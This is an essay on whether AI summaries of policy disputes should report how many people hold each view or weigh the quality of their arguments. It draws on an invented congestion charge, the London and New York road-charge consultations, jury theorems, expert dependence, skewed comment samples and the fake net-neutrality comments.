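# When AI systems should report how many people hold a view and when they should weigh the arguments

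## Two ways to report a policy dispute

People increasingly ask AI systems what a disputed political proposal would do, who objects to it, and whether the objections are any good. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects people to learn about politics mainly through machines, by reading AI summaries of the news. Governments already use AI to process what the public sends them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool that extracts topics from replies to public consultations and presents them to policymakers in dashboards (DSIT, *Consult*). According to Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, the tool grouped more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours.

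A summary can describe a policy dispute in two ways. A *headcount* states how many people, experts, documents or studies take each side, for instance "most of the comments oppose the plan". An *argument assessment* states how well each side's reasons and evidence support its conclusion, for instance "the forecast of less traffic rests on measurements before and after similar schemes, and the forecast of closed shops rests on a guess". A *stance* is the side that a person or text takes on a stated question, such as for or against. A headcount requires only stances, while an argument assessment requires the reasons behind them and some way of checking those reasons, and can leave the numbers out. The two can easily favor opposite sides, because the more popular side may have the weaker case.

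A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It acquires this ability in training on a very large body of writing, and further training steers it towards answers that human raters prefer. When someone asks about a policy, the system often adds a step called retrieval: it fetches documents, such as news reports or the comments themselves, and places them in the model's input. The model then compresses all this into a short text, so that a thousand comments may become two hundred words. If the system also runs software that classifies and tallies every comment, the word "most" in the result reports a real count. Otherwise "most" may simply be the word that fitted the sentence. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides such work in government into collection, interpretation,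 synthesis and drafting, and rates models as perhaps most capable at drafting, which means that a fluent summary is poor evidence that the earlier steps went well. Compression also discards things, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) stresses that a usable summary of hundreds of comments has to keep minority views. (What makes a summary fair is a question for a later section.)

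A headcount is easier to get right than a report on the arguments. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models agreed with human labels 93 to 96% of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. The researchers also asked each model to name every comment's main argument in a word or two. One model produced 137 different labels on average and another 237, and the overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The researchers acknowledge that some of that gap is only vocabulary, because one model may write "cost" where another writes "expense". When the models had to choose from 17 categories drawn up by human experts, the deepest disagreements vanished, but the researchers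 believe the list suppressed the differences without resolving them. Even a statement such as "there are six arguments in favour" therefore depends on someone's decision about where one argument ends and the next begins.

### An invented congestion charge

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre and asks the public for comments. It receives 1,000, of which 800 oppose the charge and 200 support it. Of the opposing comments, 600 are copies of one campaign letter; everyone else wrote their own text. The city also polls a random sample of residents, and it asks twelve transport economists whether traffic will fall. Ten expect it to.

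| | Against | For | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 800 | 200 | – |
| Distinct texts | 201 | 200 | – |
| Distinct arguments in the comments | 4 | 6 | – |
| Residents in the poll | 42% | 48% | 10% |

A summary of the consultation could open with "80% oppose", which is true of the comments. It could also open with "201 distinct texts oppose and 200 support", counting the 600 copies as one text and adding the other 200 opposing comments. On that count the two sides are almost even. If the poll is accurate, the summary could also say "more residents support than oppose", although neither side has half the city. A fourth true opening is "most of the experts asked expect less traffic". All four would be accurate, but each would give readers a very different idea of the dispute.

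These figures count different things, so none of them is the only honest one. Counting the copies of the letter as one is correct for someone who wants to know how many separately written texts arrived, but wrong for someone who wants to know how many people responded, since 600 people sent that letter. None of the four figures shows whether the charge is a good policy. The tally of six arguments against four doesn't show this either, because one sound argument can outweigh six weak ones.

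Something similar happened in London in 2022, when Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consulted on extending its charge for more polluting vehicles to the whole city. TfL's *Report to the Mayor* (2022) covers 57,913 responses. Of the roughly 48,000 that answered the question about timing, 59% answered that the extension should not happen at all. Excluding responses organised by campaign groups raised that figure to 68%, the reverse of the effect in the invented case. It rose because supporters' campaigns had supplied answers to the survey question, so TfL could count them, while the opposing campaign's letter, which 4,726 people sent, stated a general objection. TfL analysed the letter's themes but left it out of the percentage.

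Polls did not settle the matter either. In July 2022 YouGov polled 1,245 Londoners for City Hall and found 51% for the extension and 27% against, according to the Mayor of London's *Nearly twice as many Londoners support expansion of the ULEZ* (2022). In November another YouGov poll found 34% for and 51% against, according to *Majority oppose Sadiq Khan's ULEZ expansion* (Rogers, 2022), an article by a Conservative member of the London Assembly. Opinion may have changed in those four months, but the wording of the July question may also have favoured supporters. It began "To tackle air pollution in the capital" and offered three ways to say yes (earlier, on the proposed date, later) and one way to say no.

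In New York the comments leaned the other way. Streetsblog New York City reported that 60% of the 25,628 comments on the planned Manhattan toll were supportive and 32% were opposed (*Supporters of Congestion Pricing Outnumbered Foes 2-1 in Final Input*, 2024). Nine months later, just before the toll began, a poll cited in Yang's *Essays in the Economics of Transportation* (2025) put voter support at 29%. People who choose to comment can evidently be either more or less supportive than the public.

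### Four requests in the same words

Suppose a resident of the invented city types "What's the story with the congestion charge?" into a chatbot. The resident may want to know any of the following:

- What do people think? The poll answers this, within its margin of error. The comments answer a narrower question, about the people who wrote in.
- What do experts think? This calls for a headcount too, of a much smaller group, and it is only as good as the question that the experts received. The twelve economists gave a forecast about traffic. Nobody asked them whether the city should introduce the charge.
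- What are the arguments? A list of the four arguments against and the six for would do. Such a list is neither a headcount nor an assessment, since it leaves open both how many people hold each argument and whether any of them is sound.
- Which side is right? Here the resident wants an argument assessment, and probably a verdict on top of it.

Much of the trouble comes from answering a different question from the one the user asked. If someone asks which side is right and the system replies that most people oppose the charge, they may infer that the charge is a mistake. If it instead lists points for each side, the list can make the cases look equally strong when they are not, a fault journalists call false balance.

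People confuse the requests even when no AI is involved. When reports of the London result leaked, opponents said that Londoners had rejected the plan. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, answered that the consultation was "not a referendum" and that he would take on board the substantive points people had made, as the Enfield Independent reported. By his account, the consultation was meant to gather arguments. But according to one petition in the *Report to the Mayor*, he had promised not to press ahead if the public overwhelmingly rejected the plans, in which case its purpose was to measure how many people were opposed.

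### Facts, values and interests

Debate textbooks call "The city should introduce the charge" a proposition of policy, meaning one that argues for or against a course of action. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the textbook scheme, which has two other categories. Propositions of fact are claims that evidence could in principle settle, and propositions of value judge merit, morality or importance. A policy dispute usually contains both, along with conflicting interests, because the policy leaves some people better off and others worse off. The number of people who hold a view means something different for each of these three parts of the dispute.

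The factual part of a policy dispute, such as whether traffic will fall, doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, so a count of opinions matters only as evidence of the truth, and a measurement can replace it. When the Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked about New York's tolls, it asked whether they would substantially reduce congestion inside the zone and whether they would substantially increase it just outside, not whether they were a good idea. The panellists' remarks included details that a tally would omit. Several were sure of a reduction but unsure whether it would be "substantial", and some wrote that nobody could know how much traffic would be displaced. The tolls began in January 2025, and the MTA, the authority that runs them, reported 11% less traffic entering the zone in the first year, which made the number of economists who had predicted a reduction largely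 irrelevant to that question.

Judgements of value are harder, because philosophers disagree about what counting them could show. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, contrasts friends choosing a restaurant with doctors choosing a treatment. The friends have different tastes, none of them mistaken, so a good procedure treats each friend fairly. The doctors all want the patient to live, so a good procedure finds the right treatment, even if it ignores some of them. Mulligan thinks most politics resembles the doctors' case, since people who argue about abortion or climate policy believe there is a correct answer and the other side has missed it. A vote would then express a belief about which policy is right, and a count of votes might be evidence for that policy.

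Value pluralism, the view that some goods have no common measure, makes it hard to treat a count of people's values as evidence of the correct answer, because there may not be one. Mulligan, who accepts pluralism, gives the case of a commander who can save either Chartres cathedral or some of his soldiers. He responds to the difficulty by arguing that citizens often share at least a thin goal, such as justice. That may be enough to show that they are arguing about the same thing, but it gives little help in writing a summary, because the two sides of a road toll dispute disagree about what justice requires. It is safer to read a count of values only as a report of how widely people hold a judgement.

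When a dispute is about interests, a count shows how many people gain or lose but not how much. Mulligan imagines a city choosing between a ballet company and better libraries. A majority may vote for the libraries even though the ballet would bring its fans more pleasure than the libraries would bring their readers. Whether someone counts as a winner or a loser can also depend on what is included, as with New York's congestion toll. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* estimates that a driver benefits on a trip into the zone only if an hour saved is worth more than $153 to them. That threshold drops to at most $21 when the estimate includes the same drivers' toll-free trips elsewhere, which also become slightly faster.

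A stance reduces all of this to a single "for" or "against". Yang surveyed people in and around New York before and after the toll began. Those whose own commutes had become faster noticed the improvement but were no more likely than others to move towards supporting the toll. In an experiment within the survey, she showed some respondents that the toll had cut driving times. They became 9 percentage points more likely to support it, though for nearly all of them the figures had nothing to do with their own travel. So at least some of the opposition rested on a factual belief, which a count of opponents would not have shown.

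Expert headcounts can also combine factual questions with value judgements. On Australia's National Economic Panel, 96% of the economists agreed that wider use of congestion charges, with the proceeds used to lower other taxes, would make citizens "on average better off". Economists in the United States responded to the same statement in the Kent Clark Center's *Congestion Pricing* poll. The statement is partly a forecast, but "on average" also involves weighing some people's gains against others' losses. Whether a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another is a value judgement, and economists have no special authority on it.

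Some disputes are more factual than others. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined three debates about the risks of AI and found that the speakers disagreed more often about what would happen and how the world works than about what would be desirable. Those speakers were experts or close to it, and residents writing to their city about a toll may well disagree about different things. In New York, the main forecast came true but the argument continued. In Yang's surveys, support rose from 38% before the toll to 41% after it.

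## When the number of people holding a view is evidence for it

Ten of the twelve economists in the invented city expect the congestion charge to reduce traffic. Suppose the other two expect no reduction. A resident who knows little about transport has some reason to side with the ten. The strength of that reason depends on how often such economists are right and on whether each one's view adds evidence beyond what the others provide. Probability theory gives exact answers for simple cases, which make the problems with real counts easier to see.

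### The jury theorem and the margin

The basic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812. According to the theorists Dietrich and Spiekermann, people then forgot the theorem until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, sets out the assumptions. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, whichever answer that is, and p is above one half. The votes are also independent given the truth: once we fix which answer is correct, learning how one person voted doesn't help to predict how another did. The probability that a majority of n voters is right is then

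P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h greater than n/2,

where h is the number of correct votes and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. As the group grows, the figure approaches certainty. If p is below one half, everything runs in reverse, and a larger group is more reliably wrong.

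This doesn't yet help the resident. The theorem gives the chance that a majority will turn out to be right before anyone has voted, whereas the resident already knows that the vote was ten to two and wants to know whether traffic will fall. For that we need to compare how probable such a vote is in each of the two possible worlds. If the charge will reduce traffic, the probability that a particular group of a experts predicts a reduction while the other b experts predict none is p^a × (1 − p)^b. If the charge won't reduce traffic, the same pattern has probability (1 − p)^a × p^b. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

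(p / (1 − p))^(a − b)

With p = 0.6, each expert in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each expert against divides them by 1.5. Ten experts in favour and two against leave a margin of eight, and 1.5 to the power of 8 is about 26, so the count favours a reduction by 26 to 1.

That figure is the strength of the evidence, and the resident still has to combine it with what they believed before. Someone who started at even odds should now be 96% confident that traffic will fall. Someone who had good reason to give it a 1% chance should now be about 21% confident. Condorcet left this starting point out of his formula, and List restored it.

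The ratio depends on the vote counts only through the margin a − b, so a nearly even vote can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second has the larger margin, 14 against 12, and so gives the stronger evidence. With p = 0.6, the ratio is about 130 to 1 for the first jury and 292 to 1 for the second.

If we know that every juror is right 60% of the time, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on the margin, not on the size of the jury. Most people will find that hard to believe, and I think they are right to, because the calculation takes the jurors' competence as known. If a thousand jurors were that good, they would almost never split nearly evenly, so such a split suggests that they are barely better than a coin. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*,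 drop the assumption and use the vote to help estimate the jurors' competence. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin. In practice a panel's competence is nearly always unknown, so a summary needs to give both the number who agree and the size of the panel. For example, "ten of twelve" carries more information than either "83%" or "a margin of eight".

### When ten experts count as one

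The ratio of 26 to 1 also depends on the twelve economists being *independent sources*, meaning that they reached their views separately, so each adds information. Suppose all ten who predict a reduction got their view from one study, which none of them checked, while the other two worked separately. The ten then count as one source. The margin goes from plus eight to minus one, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 to the power of −1, or about 0.67, which slightly favours the view of the other two.

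Most panels lie somewhere between these extremes. Where experts give numbers, such as the percentage by which traffic will fall, there is a simple way to measure the overlap. Assume that every forecast has the same error variance and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of n such forecasts has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single forecast. The average of m independent forecasts has 1/m times that of a single forecast. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

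m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* traces this way of counting to a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler. If the errors of the twelve economists have a correlation of 0.3, the panel is worth 12/4.3, or about 2.8 independent economists. A hundred economists with the same correlation are worth about 3.3, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. This correlation is hard to estimate in advance, because nobody can observe the errors until the outcome is known. Agreement alone is a poor guide to it, because accurate forecasters who worked separately will also agree.

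Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a "fundamental tension" between experts' competence and their independence. Economists become good at forecasting traffic by reading the same literature and learning the same methods, so one misleading result can mislead all of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artefact of the theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some rival theorems imply that a fairly small group is best, or that even an enormous one can be wrong.

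### Can agreement count when it isn't independent?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this through the case of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether the novice should side with the expert more colleagues agree with. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, hearing the same rumour from a fourth person who merely passed it on shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

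Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. Goldman says Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to follow X when the claim is true than when it is false. Y can fail this test without always following X. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume experts are independent, and so count them, unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share a teacher or some other influence. He allows that numbers may be decisive when nearly all the experts are on one side and each is somewhat independent. When the split is more even, he thinks the smaller group may well provide the better evidence, if its members are more reliable or less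 dependent on one another. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he wouldn't tell a novice to believe the creationists.

Others think Goldman dismissed dependent agreement too quickly. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent agreement is worthless in general and argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents an objection from Jennifer Lackey that concerns how a person came to rely on someone else. In Barnett's example, Chad copies an answer from Beth on a logic exam. If he copies blindly, his answer is worthless to an observer who has seen Beth's. But if he first looked for mistakes, or satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his agreement does seem to be some evidence, even though he depends on her.

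Barnett argues that Chad's agreement with Beth is additional evidence unless someone who knew her answer could have predicted his with certainty. His agreement adds nothing if he would have copied whatever she wrote, but it is evidence if he might have found a mistake and changed the answer.

Suppose Beth is right 60% of the time, and Chad has a 50% chance of catching any mistake she makes and never changes a correct answer. Chad will always agree with Beth when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. Agreement from an independent student of Beth's ability would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Similarly, suppose that of the ten economists who relied on one study, nine took it on trust and one re-ran the analysis with a 50% chance of finding any error. The ratio against the two dissenters then rises from 0.67 to 1.33, and the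 count again favours a reduction. So I think Coady and Lackey are right that dependent agreement can be valuable, and Goldman's condition already explains why, because someone who checks a claim is more likely to agree with it when it is true. *Value of Independence Between Experts* also argues that a group with a wide range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

Another of Barnett's cases challenges the idea that people's judgments count as separate evidence whenever they work separately. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by watching how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person, Dawn, watches their heads instead, which is equally reliable. The millions judge a particular chicken to be male, and Dawn judges it to be female. An onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all used the same method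 and their judgments in effect count as one. This is true even if each of them discovered the method alone. The same reasoning applies to ten economists who have never met but all use the same traffic model.

A shared interest can make agreement weaker evidence, as a shared method can. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the companies' interests explain even part of that gap, ten favourable company-sponsored reports provide much less than ten reports' worth of evidence.

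### Once the reasons are known

A count of experts is useful to someone who can't evaluate their reasons. According to a well-known argument, it isn't useful to someone who can. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and that evidence leads experts to believe it. The experts' belief is connected to the truth only through the evidence, so a person who has the evidence learns nothing more from knowing how many experts it persuaded.

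This is called screening off. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) says that one fact screens off another if the second is evidence for some conclusion but makes no difference once the first is known. His example is a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

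Weatherson argues mainly against the opposite principle, that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it, so that the evidence adds nothing once we know the judgement. He thinks many philosophers rely on this principle without stating it, especially those who hold that two equally capable people who disagree should settle on a view midway between theirs. If my judgement already takes all my evidence into account, your contrary judgement balances it exactly, and neither of us has anything else to appeal to.

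Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defends a *total evidence view*, on which what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. To show that opinions still matter when the argument is available, he describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture, understands every line of the proof, and correctly recognises it as sound. The mathematician then shows it to one colleague after another, and each examines it carefully and independently and declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain, because people make mistakes in reading proofs and the colleagues' verdict is evidence that the mathematician may have made one.

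In another of Kelly's cases, friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another, normally just as good at arithmetic, gets $450. Since $450 is more than the whole bill, the first friend can give the second friend's opinion almost no weight.

The two cases differ in how sure the reader can be of having judged the argument correctly. Suppose I start with an even chance that an argument is sound, and I judge arguments like it correctly 90% of the time. If I find it sound, the odds that it is sound become 9 to 1. If a specialist who is right 95% of the time then finds it unsound, and our errors are unrelated, the odds drop to 9 to 19, so I should now think it is probably unsound. If I had only needed to check simple arithmetic, which I get right 999 times in 1,000, I would still be 98% confident that I was right after the specialist disagreed.

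Screening off is therefore correct for a reader who has all of the relevant reasons and makes no mistakes in assessing them. An expert's opinion adds something to the extent that the reader falls short of this, which can happen in several ways:

- The reader can't check a step. Goldman points out that novices usually lack some of an expert's premises and are worse at seeing whether the premises support the conclusion.
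- The expert has considered objections that don't appear in the argument. A transport economist who has read fifty failed forecasts, and still makes this one, has ruled out problems that a one-page summary never mentions.
- The stated argument is only part of what convinced the expert, who may also be drawing on years of similar cases.
- The reader may have misjudged the argument without noticing, as in Kelly's example of the proof.

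An AI summary makes the first three of these more likely because it shortens the arguments. A resident who reads two sentences on why the ten economists expect less traffic has not seen enough of their reasoning to make their opinion redundant as evidence. If the resident could see counts of cars from before and after the charge began, the economists' forecasts would add much less.

On Kelly's view, as more people judge the same evidence independently, their opinions make up a growing share of the total evidence and eventually outweigh the original evidence. But he adds that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at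 Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that the students in each group had reached their view by reasoning separately. They had mostly absorbed it from their teachers, so a poll of both departments would mainly have measured what the teachers thought.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Even when people form their views completely independently, a count of their conclusions can contradict a count of their reasons. The standard example is a court of three judges who all correctly apply the rule that the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

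| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges accepts that the contract was valid, a majority accepts that the defendant broke it, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two. The court's positions are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call a more general version the discursive dilemma.

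The gap between support for each premise and support for the conclusion can widen as the number of premises grows. Suppose people support a charge only if they believe that traffic will fall, that the money will go to buses and that the scheme will be cheap to run. A fifth of people doubt only the first claim, another fifth only the second, and another fifth only the third. Each claim has 80% support, but only 40% of people support the charge. A summary of the reasons could truthfully list three points on which "most people agree" and leave readers expecting a majority in favour, while a summary of stances would show a majority against.

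Neither way of counting is always more accurate. Suppose each of the three judges is right 60% of the time on each issue, independently. If the defendant is liable, taking a majority on each issue and then drawing the conclusion gets the right result 42% of the time, while a majority vote on liability gets it only 30% of the time. If the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it, the vote on liability is right 85% of the time and the issue-by-issue method 77%. When a system tallies arguments and stances separately, the two tallies are likely to conflict occasionally, even if it counts correctly.

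### Counting studies

Vote counting, the usual method of counting studies instead of people, can also fail badly, even when every study is honest and independent. It sorts studies into those that found an effect and those that didn't, and takes the majority result as the answer.

A study normally reports an effect when its result is statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that a result at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Small studies often miss real effects. Suppose ten cities have tried a charge that really does reduce traffic, and each city's study has a 30% chance of detecting the reduction. The probability that a majority of the studies (at least six) detect it, calculated with the binomial formula from the jury theorem, is about 5%. Adding more studies of the same kind makes a correct majority even less likely, because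 each study is right less than half the time. With 100 such studies, the probability is less than one in 10,000.

The votes are still informative if we read them properly. List shows that the rule about margins holds only when voters are equally reliable whichever answer is true, and studies are far from meeting that condition. In this example, a study reports an effect 30% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 6. A negative result is common either way (70% against 95%), so it multiplies the odds by only 0.74. Three positive studies and seven negative ones therefore give a likelihood ratio of 6 cubed times 0.74 to the power of 7, or about 25 to 1 in favour of the charge, even though most of the studies are negative. This assumes that all ten studies are made public. If journals or sponsors hold back negative results,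 the positive ones are weaker evidence.

A better method is meta-analysis, which combines the studies' measurements instead of counting their verdicts. If the ten studies are the same size and measure the same effect, averaging their estimates reduces the random error by a factor of about three. The pooled result would then detect the reduction more than 99% of the time, while a majority of the same ten studies would detect it only 5% of the time.

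Some AI search tools nevertheless present research as a tally. Consensus answers questions from a database of 200 million papers and displays a "Consensus Meter" for yes-or-no questions. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, the tool finds papers by matching both meaning and keywords, and ranks them by citation count, recency and journal impact. In an example from Singapore Management University's library, someone asked whether chess training causally improves children's academic performance. The meter showed seven studies for "yes" (41%), two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no".

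This tally is hard to interpret. If we treat the seven and the four as experts who are each right 60% of the time, and ignore the rest, the odds favour "yes" by about 3 to 1. If "yes" and "no" meant significant and non-significant results from studies like those in the ten cities, the odds would be more than 80,000 to 1. Nobody should believe the second figure, because some negative results probably never appeared, but we can't tell from the tally alone which calculation is closer to the truth, or whether chess raises marks by a lot or hardly at all. The ranking also affects which papers are counted, and ranking by citations may favour papers that draw on one another.

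SMU Libraries asks whether users can trust the papers that say "yes". The tool's details, which the library calls "proxy signals for quality", offer some help. They include the papers' average age, citations and journal rank, and how many are randomised controlled trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance. In another of the library's examples, three of the 16 "yes" papers were such trials. For a question about causes, those three may matter more than the other 13 together, but users who don't open the details won't see this because the meter gives every paper one vote.

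### Counting judgements of value

All of these calculations assume that the question has a correct answer. In the handbook version of their review, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the "main metaphysical assumption" behind jury theorems. "Traffic will fall" satisfies it, but "It is unfair to charge people for driving to work" may not. If there is no correct answer, p has no meaning and the likelihood ratio can't be calculated.

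If, as Mulligan supposes, such questions have correct answers, a count is evidence only if people are right more often than not, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether they are. Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise is a track record that outsiders can check. Ordinary people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust. Judgements of fairness can't be checked in this way. They are also unlikely to be independent, since people take many of their values from families, churches and political parties. Kelly makes the same point about religion, arguing that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in past decades.

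The number of people who hold a value can still matter a great deal, whether or not it is evidence of anything. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes an old debate over whether we want political outcomes to be right or fair. If we want them to be fair, the number of people on each side matters in itself. For a choice between two options, majority rule is provably the only method that always treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. That is a good argument for letting the majority decide whether to have the charge, but it gives the minority no reason to think it was mistaken.

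With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of residents rank the charge first, a parking levy second and doing nothing last. Another third rank the levy first, doing nothing second and the charge last, and the rest rank doing nothing first, the charge second and the levy last. Two thirds then prefer the charge to the levy, two thirds prefer the levy to doing nothing, and two thirds prefer doing nothing to the charge. A summary could truthfully report any of these majorities, and each would suggest a different policy.

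## Skewed samples of voices

The calculations above took the votes as given, but an AI system that summarises a dispute rarely has a whole group's votes. It has the comments people chose to send, or the pages a search returned. These usually form a *skewed sample*, in which the mix of stances differs from the mix in the group readers assume it represents.

The size of the skew follows a simple rule. Let the odds be the number of opponents divided by the number of supporters. Then

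odds in the sample = odds in the group × (chance that an opponent enters the sample ÷ chance that a supporter does)

If a town is evenly split on a proposal and opponents are four times as likely to write in, a summary of the comments would report about 80% opposition. Ten thousand comments gathered in the same way would still show about 80%. Skews also multiply, so if opponents are twice as likely to write, and the local paper is twice as likely to print an opponent's letter, a model whose input is the letters page will also get four opposing letters for every supporting one.

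### Who answers a call for comment

Very few people respond when governments ask the public about AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments that did so. Australia received 510 responses, the United States 326 (about one per million inhabitants) and Colombia 73. None of the three advertised its call widely, and Aaronson and Moreno observe that those who do respond tend to be policy insiders, whose views policymakers already hear.

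The mix of respondents also varied widely by country. Individuals sent 74% of the American responses and 36% of the Australian ones that the government published. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 responses came from academia, and the breakdown lists only one under "individuals". A summary that opened with "respondents want" would therefore describe mostly private citizens in the United States and mostly academics in Colombia.

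To correct for such differences, an analyst needs to know who the respondents are, and this information is often missing. About a third of the individuals who wrote to the American agency stayed anonymous. The anonymous writers strongly favoured open-source AI, so discarding their comments, even as routine data cleaning, would have changed the balance of opinion. Colombia's form asked about sex, ethnicity and disability, but Aaronson and Moreno still found it hard to distinguish comments by individuals from those by organisations.

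### Weighting the congestion-charge comments

Suppose the invented city does know whether each of its 1,000 commenters drives. Half of all residents drive, but nine tenths of the commenters do.

| | Comments | Against | Share against | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 900 | 780 | 87% | 50% |
| Non-drivers | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 100% |

The standard correction is *post-stratification*. The analyst sorts the sample into groups whose true sizes are known, works out the share against in each group, and averages the shares using the true sizes:

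0.5 × 86.7% + 0.5 × 20% = 53.3%

Weighting lowers the opposition figure from 80% to 53% because each non-driver's comment counts nine times as much as a driver's. This makes the result fragile. If ten more of the non-drivers had been opposed, the weighted figure would have been five points higher, whereas the same change among drivers would have raised it by about half a point.

The poll of residents found 42% against, so a gap of 11 points remains. It arises partly because the poll included people who were unsure, and hardly anyone writes to the city to say that they are unsure. Among poll respondents who took a side, 47% were against.

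The rest of the gap comes from who chose to write within each group. Suppose the city has 200,000 adults, and the poll found drivers 64% against and 26% for, and non-drivers 20% against and 70% for, which average out to the poll's overall 42% against and 48% for. Then 780 of the 64,000 opposed drivers wrote in, about 12 in every 1,000, compared with 120 of the 26,000 drivers who support the charge, fewer than 5 in every 1,000. Among non-drivers, about 1 in 1,000 wrote in on either side. Weighting corrects the excess of drivers, but opposed drivers remain overrepresented because it treats the 900 drivers who wrote as a fair sample of all drivers in the city.

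Finer groups would help if they captured why people wrote. Drivers who commute into the centre have more to lose than drivers who never go there, so weighting by commute would probably bring the figure closer to the poll. But the city would need commute data for both the commenters and everyone else, and it couldn't weight by how annoyed people are, because no census records that.

Counting the campaign letter as one text changes the figures again. If all 600 people who sent it are drivers, the drivers' comments become 181 against and 120 for, and opposition is 50% without weighting and 40% with it. The same comments can therefore show 80%, 53%, 50% or 40% opposition, depending on whether the city merges the letters and whether it weights the comments, and readers of the summary may not be told about either decision. The 40% figure is close to the poll's 42% only by luck. Merging the letters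 discards 599 real opponents, which happens to offset the fact that opposed drivers were more likely to write than other drivers.

### Comments that nobody wrote

American federal agencies have faced this problem on a much larger scale. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a regulation must usually publish a proposal, let interested persons submit "data, views, or arguments", and consider what they send before it issues the final rule. Courts have read the Act as also requiring agencies to respond to significant comments. Lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment rulemaking. The comments aren't votes, because other statutes specify which factors an agency must weigh, and an agency that simply followed the majority of its commenters would be ignoring those factors.

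People have paid to make the majority look large. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proceeding drew a record of more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. An industry group, Broadband for America, had spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million to a single 19-year-old college student. The industry's comments supported repeal and the student's supported keeping the rules, so a count of the raw comments would have been badly wrong about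 both sides.

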